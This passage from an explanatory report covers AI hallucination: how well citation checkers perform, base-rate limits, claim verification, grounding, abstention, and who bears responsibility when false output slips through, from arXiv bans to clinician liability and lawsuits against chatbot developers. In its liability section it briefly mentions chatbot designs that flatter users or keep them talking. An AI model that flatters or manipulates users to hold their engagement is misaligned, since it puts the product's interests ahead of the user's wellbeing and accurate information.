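Badalova and Mayr tried five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic:

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Missed | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 (39%) |
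| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 (28%) |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to poor extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to formatting and gaps in the databases. Some tools were also used on papers they weren't designed for. HalRef is built for papers in the layout of the ACL language-technology conferences, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, all focused on computing or related sciences.

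The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. The problem references included real papers with a wrong DOI or venue, so the table doesn't show how well the tools catch entirely fabricated references.

Some tests don't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a trial of another checker on 100 references that were all known fakes. A program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score on such a test.

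### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a tool with few false alarms can produce mostly wrong flags, because genuine references vastly outnumber fabricated ones. Suppose that 0.3% of references are fabricated, close to the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers. Assume also that a tool catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine references. These two rates are assumptions, not measurements of any product. For 100,000 references, the result would be:

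| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Genuine | 997 | 98,703 | 99,700 |
| Total | 1,282 | 98,718 | 100,000 |

share of flags that are right = 285 / 1,282 ≈ 22%

Catching every fabrication would raise this share only to 23%, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 36%. If false alarms occurred at random, about 40% of honest papers with 50 references would get at least one flag, so a flag alone is a poor reason to accuse an author.

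The tool would still save a lot of work. At two minutes per reference, looking up the 1,282 flagged references would take 43 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report in *Phantom References* that the computing for RefChecker, which they built, cost about four US cents per paper in one large scan.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 checkers, twelve of them language models working from memory, and found false alarm rates from 4% to 70%. The checker with the 4% rate only tested whether a DOI existed, and it caught just 22% of the false references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most, 92%, with a false alarm rate of 16%. If 2% of references were false, no checker would be right in more than about 16% of its flags. The hardest errors for most of the models were swapped authors and titles that differed from a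 real one by a word or two.

Models with access to databases caught more false references but also wrongly flagged more genuine ones. They tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from at least one database. Kim and colleagues got better results by having a rule-based program settle the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. Those rates are probably the best it could achieve, because the team developed the program alongside the test. If only 0.3% of references were false, about one in 13 flagged references would actually be false. The study's language models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better.

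Large audits show that much lower false alarm rates are possible. Topaz's system labelled 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, and 林 reports that it was 91% accurate. If that accuracy held for all 4,046, about 360 were false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references in the audit. The system's strict filters may also have excluded some fabricated references.

### Does the source support the claim?

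An unsupported citation can pass every step of a reference check. To catch it, a checker has to obtain the text, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) built a tool that attempts all three and measured how well it performed each step.

The tool found the full text of 58% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, where an unsupported claim could matter most to patients. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy. When the tool had a full paper, its top three choices included the right passage for 68% of claims, compared with 98% when it searched only an abstract.

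On eight real manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the tool's verdict was the more cautious "partially supported" and the annotator's was "supported". The median run took 11 minutes per manuscript, so a reviewer could use the tool to decide which sources to read.

*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score, with about 87% of claims classified correctly on a benchmark called SCitance. The system first compares a claim with the cited paper's abstract and fetches the full text only if the abstract is inconclusive. However, the benchmark's contradicted claims are real sentences that GPT-3.5 negated, and Mocan and colleagues point out that the explicit negations make these claims easier to spot.

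Real unsupported citations are often subtler. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) includes a category for papers on a related topic that never discuss the claim, and another for claims that go further than the evidence. For example, a paper might show that a drug lowers blood pressure in men over 60, but the citing author writes that it does so in adults. Two people could reasonably disagree about how serious that is, but not about whether the paper exists.

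Models also make different kinds of mistakes. When Sadeghi and colleagues gave models only abstracts, GPT-5.4 classed a third of the supported claims as lacking enough evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 classed 34% of the claims that lacked enough evidence as supported. GPT-5.4's mistakes would waste a reviewer's time, but Sonnet's are more dangerous because the reviewer might never look at them.

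Unsupported citations were common before chatbots. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 11.9% of citations in medical articles seriously misrepresented their source. This high base rate would make a claim checker's flags more reliable. If a checker had the 95% and 1% rates assumed above, about 93% of its flags would be right, but no claim checker described here comes close to those rates. The high human error rate also makes it hard to tell which unsupported citations came from a model.

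### Grounding

Grounding a model in retrieved documents makes it less likely to invent a source. In the tests described earlier, products with search did much better than models without it, although the tasks differed.

Most of the remaining errors are harder to catch because the cited work exists but doesn't fully support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined the citations that three AI research agents gave when answering biomedical questions. Nearly all the cited works existed, although one agent invented some clinical-trial numbers. Of 4,649 citations to real works, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. A language model made these classifications, and a second model classified 11% as pointing to the wrong paper.

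Grounded systems score higher on other tests. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's deep research tool and 94% of those by Claude with search. Results vary too widely across tests to give a general rate, but in all of them a reader would still have to open a substantial number of citations to check them.

Tests in medicine also show a benefit, but some errors remain. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that retrieval can improve medical answers, but they can still contain hallucinations. It proposes splitting each answer into single facts and checking them separately. Chanda's grounded system likewise made physicians more accurate overall but misled some of them.

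Even a fully supported statement may be unsuitable for the person who asked. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes three tests: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A trial in adults could pass the first two and still be a poor basis for choosing a child's dose.

### Abstention

A model that declines when unsure makes fewer false statements but also gives fewer correct answers. In Kalai's experiment, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained when the two answers disagreed. This raised the share of its answers that were right from about 53% to 75%. In the remaining quarter, the model had given the same wrong answer twice, so this method could not catch the error.

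For a reference list, this is usually a good trade, because a researcher is better off with seven real papers than with the same seven and three fabricated ones. In medicine, an abstention can do harm. Most of the severe errors in Wu's test of medical advice were omissions, and a chatbot that declines to discuss chest pain without telling the patient to seek help has left out the most important advice. It would be safer for the chatbot to decline to name a cause but still say how urgently the patient needs care. Kalai's experiment used short factual questions, so its figures don't measure how well this would work for patients.

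### Checks by people and institutions

*Clinician sign-off* has some measured effect in decision support. In the Kenyan clinics, the final notes still reflected more than half of the model's harmful recommendations, although some of these matched what the clinician had already planned. For AI scribes, Ontario's guidelines recommend that doctors review each note, but that isn't evidence of how many errors review removes. In the London diabetes case, a staff member noticed the false summary but saved it by accident. Researchers could measure the effect of review directly by counting the errors in a set of notes before and after doctors sign them.

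*Testing before procurement* can find faults. Ontario's test found errors in notes from all 20 AI scribes that the province went on to approve, although accuracy counted for little in the scoring. The test did not cover the products' use in clinics, so buying on the basis of such tests is expected to benefit patients but has not been shown to.

*Reference screening at submission* has the most direct evidence. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to the AI conference ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false alarm rate would have been about 1.3%, so the 1% assumed in the base-rate example is realistic for a large screen.

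ICLR (2026) reports a "significant false positive rate". Its system flagged some real papers because authors had translated their titles into English. At least three people reviewed each submission with a flagged reference before the organisers rejected any. The organisers declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many they rejected. ACL's final checks found false references in papers that had already passed peer review, and experts confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Screening therefore catches fabrications that reviewers miss. Neither conference reports how many fabrications the software missed.

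Journals are adopting similar screens. Sabine Kleinert, an editor at The Lancet, told 林 in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (2026) that its journals automatically check new manuscripts for unverifiable references, but that current tools can't reliably identify highly realistic fakes. The head of Grounded AI, which sells a checker, told Naddaf and Quill that the checker flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. He takes this as a sign that publishers already catch many of them, though some of the difference could arise because journals reject careless papers for other reasons. Most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced from preprints remained in the journal versions, but their data end in August 2025, before some of these screens began. Topaz's team recommends screening before peer review. Comparing a journal's published papers from before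 and after it adopts screening would measure the effect.

*Source checks before a government publishes* are recommended, but the cases described here support them only indirectly. Newfoundland hired a firm to check its education plan after the false sources became public. Alaska's education commissioner corrected her citations before a vote but left some errors, and some of the replacement sources in the MAHA report were wrong too. Those corrections suggest that someone other than the person who assembled the references should check them, with enough time to read each source.

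Checking the flagged references would take little work. The MAHA report had 522 footnotes and seven apparently non-existent sources. A tool with the assumed rates, catching 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flagging 1% of real ones, would produce about 12 flags, seven of them correct. Real tools would probably raise more false alarms, because government reports cite web pages and official documents that scholarly databases don't cover. Of the 326 doubtful references that İlter reviewed by hand, 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses or similar material.

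### Why notes and memos are harder to check

Reference checkers work because publishers register papers in public databases. Zhao and colleagues argue that this probably makes hallucinations easiest to detect in science, and that the rates they found likely understate the problem in less structured fields.

To check a line such as "patient does not smoke" in a clinical note, someone needs a recording or a good memory of the appointment, because no database holds what the patient told the doctor. Software could compare the note with the patient's medication list, but a mismatch might be a new prescription rather than an error, and the list may be out of date. An invented examination finding is even harder to check, because a sound recording may not reveal what the doctor saw or felt.

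Policy memos mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. A checker could have used published fixture lists to find within minutes that the match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham was invented. The claims in KPMG's withdrawn report about how real organisations used AI were harder to check because the best evidence was inside those organisations. An internal memo may also give no sources, so a checker must first work out which sentences need evidence and then find someone who has it.

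## Who is held responsible?

When a false output gets past every check, the person who used it usually gets the blame, because they signed the paper or the medical note. Governments have begun to ask more of their contractors and officials, mostly through guidance. Developers face several lawsuits, but no court is known to have ruled on whether a developer is liable for an injury caused by a chatbot's medical advice.

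### Authors of invented references

Publishers hold authors responsible for everything in a paper, even if someone else or an AI tool wrote it. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* makes authors accountable for verifying all AI output, including references. A journal doesn't need to prove a chatbot was involved to hold authors responsible. Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial on academic freedom after its authors could not explain the false references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

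The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The guidelines are not binding, so editors still decide each case.

Conferences can act before publication. ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted after finding non-existent references in them, although some authors might already have made travel plans. It applied the same rule whether a person or a model had invented the reference, and later required the papers to go through the normal resubmission process. ICLR rejects papers that make extensive use of language models without disclosing it.

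The NeurIPS handbook (2026) classifies hallucinated citations as a violation of the conference's Code of Conduct. But it lists penalties, such as revoking a paper's publication, under a separate Code of Ethics, so it is less clear what penalty an author with one invented reference would face.

arXiv's penalty is harsher because it also affects an author's future papers. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a model's output. Hallucinated references count, as do leftover chatbot remarks. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed venue would then have to accept an author's later papers before arXiv would take them.

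arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said this condition would apply in some cases and typically end after three papers. Tay, a librarian in Singapore, points out that Dietterich announced the ban on X rather than on a formal policy page. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban and authors can appeal.

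The ban can also cover co-authors who never used a chatbot. Research Information reports that arXiv's code of conduct makes each author fully responsible for a paper's contents. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that this applies only to people who agreed to be listed, and that arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands. He described no such exception for small teams, whose members may know just as little about how a colleague compiled the references.

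Commentators disagree about whether the ban is fair. Dietterich argues that unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, says in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) that an invented reference deserves a speeding ticket rather than "the death penalty". Miller is right that an invented reference doesn't show that the author faked data, though it does show that the author cited a work without reading it. Still, a year's ban is a heavy penalty for a newcomer who needs papers to find a job.

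Enforcement may be a bigger problem than severity. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that staff would have to judge every case and answer the appeals. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, according to Gault (2026). If one in 100 led to a case, staff would have about 400 new cases a month. Richardson warned that authors would have little reason to check their references if staff pursued only a few cases.

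In October arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. The limit takes far less work to enforce because moderators don't have to prove wrongdoing. But it also restricts honest authors who write a lot, and it doesn't stop a single careless paper.

### The Hong Kong professor

Journals and conferences can reject a paper but cannot remove someone from a post, as an employer can. In 2025 Paul Yip, a professor of population health at the University of Hong Kong, was the corresponding author of a paper on fertility trends that cited non-existent works. *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Yip apologised and said that the lead author, his doctoral student, had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them. Yip said he learned of the problem only after the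 allegations spread online.

Yip at first said this was not a breach of academic integrity, because the paper's content was not fabricated and had passed two rounds of review. He also sat on the journal's editorial board, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025).

On 17 December the university announced that its investigation had confirmed the AI-generated references and that Yip had stepped down as associate dean, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). He also gave up research-related roles and applied to retract the paper. The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references* reported that the student faced disciplinary proceedings and that the university planned compulsory AI training for all researchers. Yip resigned from administrative and research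 roles, although The Standard's headline could suggest that he left the university.

This is a documented harm, because the university traced the false references to AI and Yip lost his post as associate dean over the affair. It also shows that responsibility can pass to a supervisor. Yip did not generate the references, but he supervised the student and put his name on the paper.

### Clinicians and the notes they sign

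A doctor who signs a note written by an AI scribe is generally held responsible for it as if they had written it. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible for the care they provide using AI. Australia's health practitioner regulator also expects clinicians to check the accuracy of AI-drafted records.

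A doctor is not automatically liable for every error in a document they sign. In a negligence claim, the patient usually has to prove that the doctor was less careful than a reasonable colleague would have been, and that this caused an injury. A doctor who missed one plausible wrong word might have been careful enough, but one who signed without reading probably was not. The doctor's employer may have to pay the compensation, but a licensing board can still discipline the doctor.

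The main objection is that nobody can catch everything. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day, each with 20 sentences. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, and at that rate the notes would contain about six a day. A doctor who caught 90% of them would still sign about three a week. Reading more slowly would catch more, but would use up the time the scribe was supposed to save. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control.

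Removing the duty would also be risky, because the doctor is often the only person who knows whether an examination took place. A better division would leave doctors responsible for errors that a careful reading reveals, and make sellers and hospitals responsible for faults that recur across many notes. In Fox's test, one product left out a spoken diagnosis in 22 consultations, a pattern that no single doctor could easily have spotted. Patients can already sue a hospital for choosing or supervising a system carelessly, but they seldom have the evidence about the product that they would need.

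### Contractors and officials

After the second discovery of false citations in Newfoundland and Labrador, the premier's office promised "strict review, human verification, and transparent quality controls", according to CTV News. It planned to create guidelines for the public service but gave no deadline or penalty. It is unclear whether the province has since adopted a binding rule. The promise covered AI "within government", so it might not have applied to Deloitte, which wrote the staffing plan as an outside contractor.

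In Australia, the federal Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI, which cover disclosure and responsibility for the result. Departments choose whether to include them. For officials' own use of AI, a federal policy updated in December 2025 requires agencies to assign responsibility for the uses it covers. In the US, the White House asked agencies in an April 2025 memorandum to consider making contractors disclose their use of AI.

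A disclosure clause would have strengthened the Australian government's position in its dispute with Deloitte, whose team had permission to use one AI tool but used two others on the footnotes. The department could have cited a breach of contract when it asked for its refund. But disclosure would not have exposed the invented quotation. To catch it, the contract would also have had to require someone to open each source before delivery, and set the refund due if nobody did.

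### Claims against developers

Injured users may prefer to sue under product liability because they don't have to prove that the company was careless. In California, where Winters and Wan's parents sued OpenAI, a product's design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A plaintiff might argue that a safer chatbot would have refused to plan a withdrawal from epilepsy medicine.

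Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2021 of a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

A false chatbot answer resembles the mushroom encyclopedia, but a design that flatters users or keeps them talking looks more like a faulty product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made roughly this distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, and let claims about the chatbot's design proceed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided those claims. If other courts follow this approach, users may find it easier to sue over missing safeguards than over the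 hallucination itself.

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which expressly counts software as a product, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. But the directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as mere information.

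In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Internal tests could be important evidence, for example if the company released a model without further safeguards after the tests showed that it often gave dangerous advice.

Winters also alleges that OpenAI put user engagement and profit ahead of public safety, CBS News reports. His claim of unlicensed medical practice does not depend on whether the advice was false, because an unlicensed person may not practise medicine even if every diagnosis is right. However, licensing laws were written for people, and a court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question. Winters would also have to show that the advice caused his embolism.

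OpenAI can also point to its warnings to users that ChatGPT can make errors. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of these warnings. But the journalist had not believed the claim, and the host had suffered no loss. A warning may protect the company less if the chatbot then gives a sick person detailed, personal instructions.

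A company can also argue that the user chose to follow the advice. In California this usually reduces the compensation instead of defeating the claim. If a jury set the damages at $1 million and found the user 40% at fault and the company 60%, the company would owe the user $600,000. A state law in force since January 2026 stops developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation. Disputing causation may be OpenAI's strongest defence against Winters and Wan's parents, because both patients had symptoms before the advice at issue.

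### Scribes and chatbots under medical device law

Medical device law could prevent some injuries by requiring evidence of safety before a product goes on sale. In the US and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, so a chatbot is not automatically a device because people use it for medical advice.

The US Food and Drug Administration can infer a product's intended purpose from its advertising as well as its label. Congress exempted some software in 2016, including certain record-keeping tools. It also exempted decision support for clinicians if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. That exemption does not cover advice given directly to patients.

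EU law has no equivalent exemption for clinicians' tools. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. If a device needs this assessment, the EU's AI Act treats the AI in it as high-risk and adds further duties.

| Software | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only transcribes speech | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |
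| Scribe that also suggests diagnoses or treatment | May be exempt if the clinician can check the basis | Usually a device |
| Chatbot marketed to diagnose patients | Usually a device | Usually a device |
| General chatbot with no stated medical purpose | Usually not a device | Usually not a device |

Scribes that summarise are harder to classify, because what they leave out can change a patient's care. In England, which is outside the EU, the National Health Service advised in 2025 that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise would probably count as a medical device. Health chatbots are hard to classify too. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a support for medical care that is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but users can ask it how urgent their symptoms are, so a regulator that looked only at the description would miss much of what the product does.

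### People without a clear remedy

A patient who follows a general chatbot's advice at home has no doctor or hospital to sue, and medical device law may not apply. The patient can then sue only the developer, and would need medical experts and the full chat record. For an injury that costs a few weeks' wages, the case could easily cost more than the patient would recover. A patient whose record contains a false diagnosis can ask for a correction under US and European privacy rules, but may have little to claim in damages if someone catches the error before treatment.

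Courts can stop a policy without compensating the people it affected. In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, the judge blocked the new grant rules but left the old grants cancelled.

A pupil who learns something false from a school's chatbot has even fewer options. US courts have generally rejected claims for "educational malpractice" since a school leaver who could barely read brought a case in California in 1976. Judges found no workable standard for good teaching and too many reasons why a pupil might fail to learn. Courts would probably reject a claim over a chatbot's wrong explanation for the same reasons, even if the school had chosen the software and required the pupil to use it. A pupil punished for handing in sources that a chatbot invented can appeal to the school, but the school may reasonably answer that checking them was part of the assignment.
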